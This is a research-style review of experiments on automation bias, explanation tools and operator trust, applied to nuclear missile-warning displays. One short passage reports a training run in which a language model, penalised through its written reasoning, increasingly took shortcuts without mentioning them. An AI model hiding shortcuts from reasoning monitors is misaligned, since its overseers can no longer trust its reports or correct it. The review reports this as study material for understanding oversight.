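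Sarter and Schroeder (2001) also report in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* that both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate and left them worse off than no aid when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays are safer in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

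The same pilots did worse with bad advice in less familiar conditions, presumably because they had less idea of what the aircraft should be doing. This is some evidence that skill matters separately from access to data. A missile-warning officer who has never seen a given kind of sensor fault may be misled just as easily, whatever the screen shows.

A status display such as "ice on the tail" still shows a diagnosis made by a machine, and a wrong one misled pilots too. In nuclear warning, the equivalent of a status display is a fused score or the label "launch detected", and the equivalent of a command display is a recommendation to retaliate. A satellite track comes a step before either, so the experiment supports keeping recommendations off the screen more directly than it supports replacing scores with tracks. It also fits the idea that a machine's errors do more harm the further the machine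 goes towards making the decision.

Bragg and colleagues consider commands appropriate when a pilot must act at once, even at the risk of sometimes acting wrongly. They prefer status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. Nuclear warning allows only minutes, but that is much longer than a pilot has in a stall, and no mistake would be worse than a launch in response to a false alarm. By their criteria, a status display suits nuclear warning better than a command does.

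### The Navy's display of evidence

After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. In early simulator tests, experienced crews made several of the same mistakes as the Vincennes's crew. They confused climbing aircraft with descending ones, attached information to the wrong track and kept their first assessment of a threat when new data contradicted it. Their existing equipment gave them the right numbers, but they had to remember and combine them under pressure.

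*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display the programme built in response. The designers wanted to avoid heavy filtering or processing and to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. The display used data the ship's systems already held. It plotted each aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed the past movements of any aircraft an officer selected. An arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had proposed after the accident.

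Another panel, "Basis for Assessment", listed the evidence for and against the system's current assessment of a track as a threat or non-threat. It also listed what was unknown and what an officer would have to assume to accept that assessment. For instance, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon. An officer who doubted this could send a friendly aircraft to find out.

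Eight expert Navy teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tested an early version of the new display. Each team worked through two peacekeeping scenarios with only its usual equipment and two with the display added. The scenarios involved many ambiguous aircraft and ships in a short time. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the important contacts at the early and middle stages, but not at the end, when the dangerous ones may have been obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data.

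Observers checked once a minute whether the two officers were looking at the display, and they were 66% of the time. The officers mostly used the panels showing altitude, movement and planned responses, which they could read at a glance. They used the list of evidence less, but rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft and found it a substantial help when data conflicted and there was time to read it. One panel, perhaps the closest thing on the screen to a classifier's output, used coloured squares to show how well a track matched the profile of a known threat. Officers did not like this panel or use it as intended, so the designers left it out of the next version.

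TADMUS provides the best evidence here that presentation matters even when the underlying data stay the same. Officers who had to build a picture from scattered numbers did worse than officers whose display showed it to them. But Morrison and colleagues could not test the panels one at a time, so we don't know how much the list of evidence contributed. They also did not report what teams did when the display's own assessment was wrong. Second-guessing involves catching wrong assessments as well as recognizing real threats faster, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the display would have stopped a crew from firing at an airliner.

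### Students, professionals and warning crews

Warning crews should be better at checking alarms than the students in Berlin, because they have training, colleagues to consult and direct lines to the sensor sites. But their alarms are far less reliable than any in the experiments. If Northrop Grumman's software left 240 false tracks for each real one, a remaining track would have about a 0.4% chance of being real, compared with 10% for an alarm in the student group with the least reliable system. The students also learned the alarm's true error rates before they began, and nobody can give a warning officer those figures for a nuclear attack.

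Still, students kept checking alarms when most were false and they had time to spare, which agrees with NORAD's record of about seven routine conferences a day. The experiments suggest that NORAD's staff might check less if they had more to do, or if a better classifier gave them alarms that were usually real.

Professional experience does not remove the danger of wrong advice. In the icing study, a wrong display led most of the professional pilots into a stall, though the sample was small, as samples of professionals usually are. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (2003) reports a firing-range experiment in which twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees and used an aid that identified targets as friend or enemy. Neither the dimmer view nor the aid's reliability had a significant effect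 on how many enemy targets they missed. With only twelve soldiers, the experiment could have failed to detect even a fairly large effect.

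## Experiments on explanation tools

Engineers who cannot make a learned model simple can still try to show why it gave a particular score. If they succeed, an officer might question the score as easily as a radar track, and the argument for sensor displays would be much weaker. The Pentagon's 2026 call for "transparent reasoning" in a missile-threat system seems to rest on that hope. For this to work, an explanation must correctly describe what the model did and help people catch more of its mistakes without leading them to reject more of its correct answers.

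### What the tools add to a score

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. To make the simplest kind, software calculates how much slightly brightening each individual pixel would change the output, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. On an infrared satellite image, the map might highlight a hot spot over a missile field or the sunlit edge of a cloud.

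Feature attribution gives each input measurement, such as speed or altitude, a positive or negative share of the score. SHAP, one such tool, made no clear difference in Guo and colleagues' house-price experiment. LIME, another common one, makes many small changes to the input, records the resulting scores and fits them with a simple formula that holds only for inputs close to the original.

Other tools explain a verdict by retrieving the past events that most resemble the new one. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggest something similar for missile warning, where an AI could compare a new infrared signature with those of known launches from the same place. If the closest matches were all test firings, the officer would know to ask whether this launch was also a test. Some tools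 instead provide a counterfactual, which is a small change to the input that would have reversed the verdict, such as "false track if the speed had been 10% lower". The officer then knows which measurement is worth checking.

A confidence figure does not explain a verdict, but it can indicate when to look for an explanation. However, a classifier must score every event, even one unlike anything in its training data, and may give such an event a high confidence score. A novelty flag warns of these events, for example by measuring how far their features lie from those of the training examples. Such a flag might have caught the erratic missile counts from NORAD's faulty chip in June 1980. It would probably have missed the test data of November 1979, because that simulated attack would have resembled the simulated attacks used to train the classifier.

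Engineers can also do without these tools by choosing a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, which makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), such models are sometimes less accurate because they may be too simple to fit the data.

### Attribution for two alarms with the same score

SHAP takes its formula from game theory. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In a model, the members are the *n* inputs, which together form the set *N*. Let *v*(*S*) be the score that the model gives when it knows only the inputs in a smaller set *S*. The share of input *i* is

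*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. This is the same as adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the score when *i* is added. The shares add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no inputs.

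With two sensors there are only two possible orders, so the satellite's share is

½ [*v*(satellite) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(radar)]

The two alarms with a silent radar and a possible echo both had a fused score of 198. Suppose the model adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and treats a missing sensor as uninformative, with a ratio of 1 and so a logarithm of 0. In the alarm with the silent radar, the satellite alone gives log 9,900, or 9.2, the radar alone gives log 0.02, or −3.9, and the two together give 5.3. The satellite's share is ½(9.2 − 0) + ½(5.3 + 3.9), which is 9.2, and the radar's is −3.9. In the alarm with an echo, the shares are 3.0 and 2.3. With this explanation, an operator who saw the same score twice can tell that the sensors disagree in one alarm and agree in the other, which the fused score alone did not show.

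It does so only because the missing sensor counts as uninformative. Many tools instead fill in a missing input with typical values from past data. A warning radar almost always reports nothing in peacetime, so its typical value is silence. Such a tool would therefore give the silent radar a share of about zero, and the disagreement would disappear from the explanation even though the model and the alarm were the same.

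Attribution also becomes misleading when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Three models could all give a log score of 10 when both sensors report a launch and 0 when neither does, but give different scores when only one does.

| Model | Score with one sensor reporting | Score with both | Share of each sensor | Score left without the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
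| Adds the evidence | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Requires both sensors | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Accepts either sensor | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The explanation is the same for all three models. An operator who learns that glare has blinded the satellite might subtract the satellite's share and conclude that 5 remains, a likelihood ratio of about 148. That is correct for the first model. The remaining ratio is 1, which is no evidence, for the model that requires both sensors, and about 22,000 for the model that accepts either.

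Warning data interact, since radar silence counts against an attack only once the missile should have come over the horizon. It would be safer to let the operator remove the satellite's data and see the new score, provided that the developers had trained the model to handle a missing sensor. The exact Shapley calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty features form more than a billion possible sets, so tools usually estimate each feature's share from a sample of the sets or use shortcuts that work only for certain models.

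### Do explanations match the model?

Explanation tools are hard to test because nobody has the true explanation of a neural network's output to compare with the tool's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests that don't require one. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned and should have changed any map that explained the network. They also trained networks on randomly labeled examples, which contained no real pattern to learn, and checked whether the maps still highlighted the features that mattered for the original task.

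Some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the data. Adebayo and colleagues compared these methods to edge detection, which traces outlines in a picture without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", even if the network did not use it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results for one such picture, of a bird. Maps based on the effect of each pixel changed a great deal as the network lost its parameters. When the method multiplied that effect by the pixel's brightness, the bird's outline stayed visible throughout. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed the checks. Many produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that had learned from random labels and could do no better than chance. For some methods, a numerical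 comparison detected a difference between the maps that was hard to see, and a warning officer would be judging by eye.

The checks are a minimum requirement, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out, since a map can change along with the model and still describe it badly. Researchers still use them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first check to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of the picture matters. Randomising HiT's parameters changed the maps considerably. This result is encouraging for models with built-in explanations, but it does not help an operator whose supplier has added a saliency tool to an existing network.

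A language model's written reasoning may leave out what mattered. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the model would not reveal errors that occur before the data reach it. The simulated attack of 1979 included messages from both satellites and radars. An attribution tool working from those messages would correctly have assigned each kind of sensor a large share of the score, and an officer might have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

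### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Researchers can test separately whether an explanation helps people catch errors by using a model whose workings are fully visible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, so its weights were a complete and accurate explanation. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model also used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

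The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. To create errors, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one with three, and the model priced both far too high. Anyone who could see the model's weights could see the bathroom weight that caused these errors.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model understood it well enough to be the best at predicting its price for a new apartment. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights corrected the inflated price less than people who did not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results.

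People made more accurate estimates for ordinary apartments with the model than without it, but they would have done even better if they had accepted its predictions unchanged. People without a model made the best estimates for the apartment with two bathrooms.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, the 1,000 participants in the third estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and this time the visible weights did no harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd apartments. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some of them a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for them but remained for the others.

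This is evidence for novelty flags and against putting the whole model on the screen. The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. How much flags would help is uncertain, because the experimenters knew which apartments were odd and flagged only those. A real flag would miss some unusual events and mark some ordinary ones, and officers might learn to ignore it. The third experiment also suggests that an officer should assess a track before seeing the score, which requires that the officer can see the track.

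### Reasons that persuade

Many earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI's advice came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI and its explanations 75%, so people would have done better by copying every AI answer. Such a result doesn't show whether the explanations helped people judge or merely persuaded them to agree.

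Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

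On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The pattern was similar for the other two tasks. Even explanations that a person had written or selected did not produce a clear gain.

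Two effects roughly cancel in the averages, because explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explaining its chosen answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions. It raised their accuracy by about 5% on the book reviews, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

The researchers also tried adding reasons for the second most likely answer, but only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on the doubtful cases, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate overall, since they could doubt the AI without knowing the right answer. Unlike warning officers, participants had the advantage of learning after every review or question whether they had been right.

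An explanation attached to a fused missile score could make a false alarm more convincing. "High speed, rising trajectory, known launch area" could describe a real attack or a false track with the same features, yet it gives the officer three reasons to believe the alarm and none to doubt it. The Navy's "Basis for Assessment" panel may be a better design because it also listed evidence against the system's conclusion.

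Experts looking at a familiar kind of evidence might do better than online volunteers. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a randomised study using written patient cases. The clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they saw a standard AI model's predictions and explanations. It fell 11.3 points below that level when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this drop.

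These explanations should have revealed the model's bias. They highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A highlighted area shows which part of an image the model relied on, but the clinician still has to work out what the model inferred from it and whether that inference was sensible. An officer looking at a saliency map of an infrared image would have to do the same in less time.

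Romeo and Conti (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review covering many fields. Explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users, but they often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. People who put more effort into checking were less complacent about wrong advice, so the review recommends explanations that prompt users to verify the answer independently.

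### Making an answer cheap to check

In one series of experiments, explanations did reduce blind acceptance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to read it. An explanation should therefore help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

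They tested this with mazes that measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time, about as often as people did alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. The highlighted route made no difference on the easy and medium mazes, but on the largest it led people to accept fewer wrong answers and, in a further analysis, also made them more accurate. Solving a large maze takes a long search, while checking a highlighted route only requires following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

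Further experiments varied how hard the explanations were to check and how much people earned for a correct answer. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right, up", took more effort to check than a highlighted line, and the easier an explanation was to check, the more it reduced acceptance of wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Similarly, Manzey's students had checked their alarms less when other work made their time more valuable.

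The mazes favour explanations in one respect, because the researchers ensured that every wrong route crossed a wall. Errors in real explanations are seldom this easy to see. For example, a classifier can mistake a glint for a missile without its explanation containing anything obviously impossible.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed more generally that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either could alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation made verification possible. The pair did better than either alone in all five cases where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, which included two of Bansal's tasks, people had done as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence.

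The match is striking but weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves after the results were known, and deciding whether an explanation "enables verification" takes judgment. Most of the failures also came from tasks such as predicting reoffending or income, where no explanation could have established the right answer.

Some evidence also suggests that the proposal is too narrow. The message about unusual apartments did not verify any price, but it led people to correct the model more. In Guo and colleagues' house-price experiment, highlighting the features that people tended to overlook reduced their errors a little further, although nobody could check the predicted price. Neither result shows people with an AI outperforming both partners alone, which is the standard Fok and Weld use. But a smaller benefit, such as a reliable sign that a particular alarm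 deserves a closer look, would still be useful to a warning officer.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation helps people check the answer than that it describes how the model actually works. In the maze, a correct route is useful even if the AI found the exit another way. This makes the failures of saliency maps less decisive. If a tool invented the reason "radar echo, bearing 350 degrees" after the fact, it would still help an officer who could look for the echo. Faithfulness matters more to the engineers and inspectors who have to predict how the model will behave next time.

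They also show how much verification could help. Suppose an AI is right only 10% of the time on a task with 1,000 possible answers, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the explanations let the person recognise every correct AI answer, the person can accept those and work out the rest alone. Together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time. Even an AI that is usually wrong does no harm when its advice is easy to check, apart from the time spent checking.

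### What an officer could verify

Some questions in missile warning, like the maze, have answers that can be checked. An officer can check whether a radar has detected an object at a certain place and time by looking at the radar's own display or telephoning the site. An explanation that points to the echo shortens that check. An explanation such as "Speed contributed +2.1 to the score" gives the officer nothing comparable to check, even if the figure is correct.

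Even with a useful explanation, the officer needs the sensor display to verify it. If the screen shows only the score and the explanation, the officer has to take "radar echo" on trust, much as the Patriot crew trusted the missile symbol. Explanations can therefore make a learned score easier to question, but mainly by directing people to measurements still available elsewhere.

Some explanations can also be used to confirm an answer but not to refute it. A valid route proves that a maze has an exit, but a route through a wall does not prove that it has none. Similarly, if an officer finds no echo where the explanation put one, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be a missile. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject an AI's correct answer because its stated reason is wrong. Hruby and Miller note that machine learning can make accurate predictions that seem illogical to people,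 so an odd explanation does not always mean a false alarm.

Fok and Weld expect that people choosing between several answers will need more than the reasons for one of them. If someone has to find the nearest of three exits, a route to the recommended exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, so they predict that seeing the best route to each would help. For a warning officer, the alternatives to an attack might include a test firing, a space launch, glare and a computer fault. The screen could show what to expect if each were true, such as "attack: radar contact expected by 02:41". The officer could then check for that contact, though several of the available minutes may have passed by 02:41.

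No explanation can verify whether a real launch is the start of a nuclear war, because that depends on decisions another government may not have made yet.

Hruby and Miller thought in 2021 that a person overseeing an AI early-warning system might find it hard to notice an error or reach an independent result in time. They wanted such systems to be transparent and understandable, and wrote that none yet existed. They also describe an arrangement in Russia in which an automatic launch warning goes to the leadership, while a duty operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the system should block the warning as a suspected error. To help that operator, an explanation would have to support a claim that superiors can check quickly. They could telephone to check that the radar at a site sees nothing, but they would have no quick way to check that a model had given too much weight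 to brightness.

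## Experiments and surveys on deference and distrust

The argument for sensor displays depends on people accepting a computer's assessment when they cannot see the reasons for it. They might instead distrust a machine they do not understand, in which case an opaque score would lead officers to dismiss real attacks along with false alarms. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have found evidence of both reactions, sometimes in the same people.

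### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

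After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person had ten real rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to answer. An obstruction partly covered the aircraft in the first five rounds and completely hid one of the three features in the last five, which were harder. After most answers, a message gave the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the person could change the answer. The message also said that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", or that it was still being tested. A computer determined at random whether the advice was right.

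People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They had no general preference for machines or for people. They changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they did so more often for the AI than for the human.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people already knew about AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners overestimate how well they understand the technology. The drop among the most knowledgeable is based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86.

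Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people with low practice scores, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased. It is unclear why knowing about AI would help someone recognise a tail fin, so the participants who knew more about AI may simply have been more attentive.

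Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to trained officers. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so many of them had no firm judgment of their own. The advice was also right only about half the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone who knew this would have ignored it. The experiment measures how willing people are to take advice, but not whether they take the right amount.

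### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the comparison group did so in 23%.

To count mistakes, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

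| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and the 18.2% both measure how often the public followed wrong AI advice in easier rounds, but with different denominators. The 9.0% is 143 of 1,592 rounds, which appear to include every easier round in which the public received AI advice, right or wrong. If the advice was wrong in half of those rounds, people followed it in 143 of about 796, or 18%. The 18.2% comes from a statistical model that used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The adjusted figures are more useful for measuring second-guessing.

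The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. If about 796 rounds had correct advice, 718 rejections would mean that the public turned it down 90% of the time. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who kept it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, but acknowledge that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

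Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, though they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task, and someone who can recognise an aircraft has good reason to reject wrong advice about it. They got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public had also answered in 2022, before tools like ChatGPT were widely used.

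The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration, since people should trust a tested system more. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. A warning crew that relies on such assurances is safe only if the testing covered the situation the crew faces.

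Neither experiment varied opacity. The AI and the human analyst both gave a one-line verdict without reasons, so a difference in how people responded to them could only show how people react to the word "algorithm".

### Advice that nobody could check

The five harder rounds more closely resemble a fused score shown without a sensor display, because the hidden feature could leave people unable to verify the advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds after advice from the AI, and 4.1 points more often after advice from the human analyst.

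People relied slightly more on advice from both machines and people when they could see less for themselves. But the harder rounds came last and apparently allowed seven seconds instead of ten, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the increase. Even if hiding the feature caused all of it, about four points is a small increase for people who had lost a third of their evidence.

Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of mistakes because nobody could verify the advice, so we don't know whether the cadets would still have done better than the public without a complete picture. If their advantage came from skill at recognising aircraft, it would probably shrink once the aircraft were hidden, but a general habit of doubting machines should still protect them.

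### Does a black box put people off?

Other researchers have studied opacity more directly, mostly in civilian life. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that a computer program predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends and relatives did. People were still reluctant to rely on the program, partly because they thought a human's way of choosing jokes was easier to understand.

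*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants, who overestimated how well they understood how doctors reach decisions. Because they believed they understood a doctor better than an algorithm, they were less willing to use the algorithm. Brief explanations of how the algorithm worked made them more willing, and a further study using Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app found a similar effect.

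Similarly, an officer might prefer a colleague's assessment of an alarm to a computer's score, even if the officer cannot explain how the colleague reached it.

These studies measured whether people wanted to use an algorithm. Unlike a patient who can choose a human doctor instead, a warning officer cannot switch to a different warning system during an alarm. Distrust of black boxes may therefore affect whether armed forces buy such a system more than how a crew responds once it is running. The findings of Yeomans and Cadario also do not show whether people who understand an algorithm are better at noticing its mistakes.

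### The same forecast with three descriptions

An experiment from the University of Cologne measured what people did with advice after they had received it. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, asked 509 online participants to forecast demand for ten products. For each product, they saw a chart of demand in the past ten periods and estimated the next. An algorithm then gave its own forecast, and they could revise theirs. The measure of reliance was

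weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) / (first forecast − algorithm's forecast)

For example, a person who starts at 800, sees a forecast of 1,000 and moves to 900 gives the advice a weight of 50%.

Everyone received the same forecasts from the algorithm. One group learned only that an algorithm had computed them. Another learned that each forecast was the average of the past ten periods. The third read that a neural network had produced them and saw an explanation of the network and its calculations.

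| What people knew about the algorithm | How well they felt they understood it (1 to 7) | Weight on advice | Average error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | 49.3% | 111 |
| It takes an average | 6.4 | 36.5% | 135 |
| It is a neural network, with an explanation | 4.6 | 55.6% | 107 |

The people who best understood the algorithm relied on it least. This supports the idea that an opaque assessment is harder to discount than a simple rule. But discounting the algorithm was a mistake, because the average was the best possible forecast for these products. Copying the algorithm's forecast every time would have reduced the average error to 66 units.

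The explanation of the neural network increased people's reliance, perhaps because it sounded impressive. After further experiments, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022), in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, concluded that people use advice much less when its source seems too simple for the task, but not when it seems too complicated. A warning officer might dismiss a sound rule about heat and speed as crude, while a description of a large neural network could make the officer more confident without helping them judge alarms.

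This is consistent with Cadario and colleagues' finding that explanations made people more willing to use medical AI. An explanation can increase or reduce reliance depending on whether the method turns out to be better or worse than people expected. We can learn little about second-guessing from either result, since the Cologne algorithm never gave bad advice. In the apartment-price experiments, which did include bad advice, people who saw a simple model's weights corrected its errors less than people who did not see them.

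Explaining an algorithm can make people less likely to follow its advice, even when they say they want the explanation. Haubitz and colleagues asked 450 students whether they would like to know how an algorithm worked before using its advice on a management task, and 94.9% said yes. The students then chose spare parts to stock, with advice from an algorithm whose answers were optimal. Those who received an explanation of the algorithm followed its advice less often than the others.

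### After people see an algorithm make a mistake

Two well-known papers on algorithms, both summarised by Haubitz and colleagues, seem to disagree. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who see an algorithm err lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person who gave similar advice. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people are generally willing to take advice from an algorithm they know little about. In their estimation tasks, participants gave its advice a weight of 34% to 52%. In an older experiment by Harvey and Fischer (1997), which used a different task, participants gave a person's advice a weight of only 20% to 30%, even when the adviser knew more.

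The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In one of Dietvorst's own studies, people who received no feedback preferred a black-box algorithm's advice to a person's. People seem to trust an opaque algorithm a fair amount at first, then lose that trust as they watch it fail. If so, opacity alone does not explain why people reject algorithms. Opacity may still worsen the loss of trust, because someone who cannot see why an algorithm failed cannot tell which of its other answers to doubt.

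Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The students in Manzey's study likewise checked less when their alarms were usually right.

In nuclear warning, officers can learn from experience how well a classifier separates launches from glare, because test firings and space launches happen regularly. They have no such experience of real attacks. Every attack warning so far has been false, so officers could only have seen a classifier's attack warnings turn out wrong, and Dietvorst's evidence suggests they would learn to distrust them. They might also trust these warnings too much if they assumed that software with an excellent record on ordinary launches was equally good at recognising an attack.

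### What officers say about trust

Surveys of military officers suggest they are selective about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 conjoint experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, people rate imaginary systems with randomly combined features, and the researcher calculates how much each feature affected the ratings.

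The officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise and when people kept some control over it. International oversight also increased their trust. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

But the officers only answered questions, and none had to decide whether to act on a wrong recommendation. The experiment varied the use, results and oversight of AI, so it also did not test whether giving reasons would change their trust. Stated trust does not settle whether officers will approve a system. Lushenko (2023) warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that they may approve technology they do not trust.

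The study of West Point cadets measured both opinions and behaviour. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree. The cadets were also more likely than the public to think AI dangerous, but they found it more exciting and scored about the same as the public on a combined index of trust (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). In the statistical model, this index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. An officer's stated scepticism about AI therefore gives little assurance that the officer will catch its errors.

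The only one of these studies set in a nuclear crisis was a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated crisis three times, first with conventional information, then with added deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-generated falsehoods, and finally with software that warned them where bias might enter their decisions.

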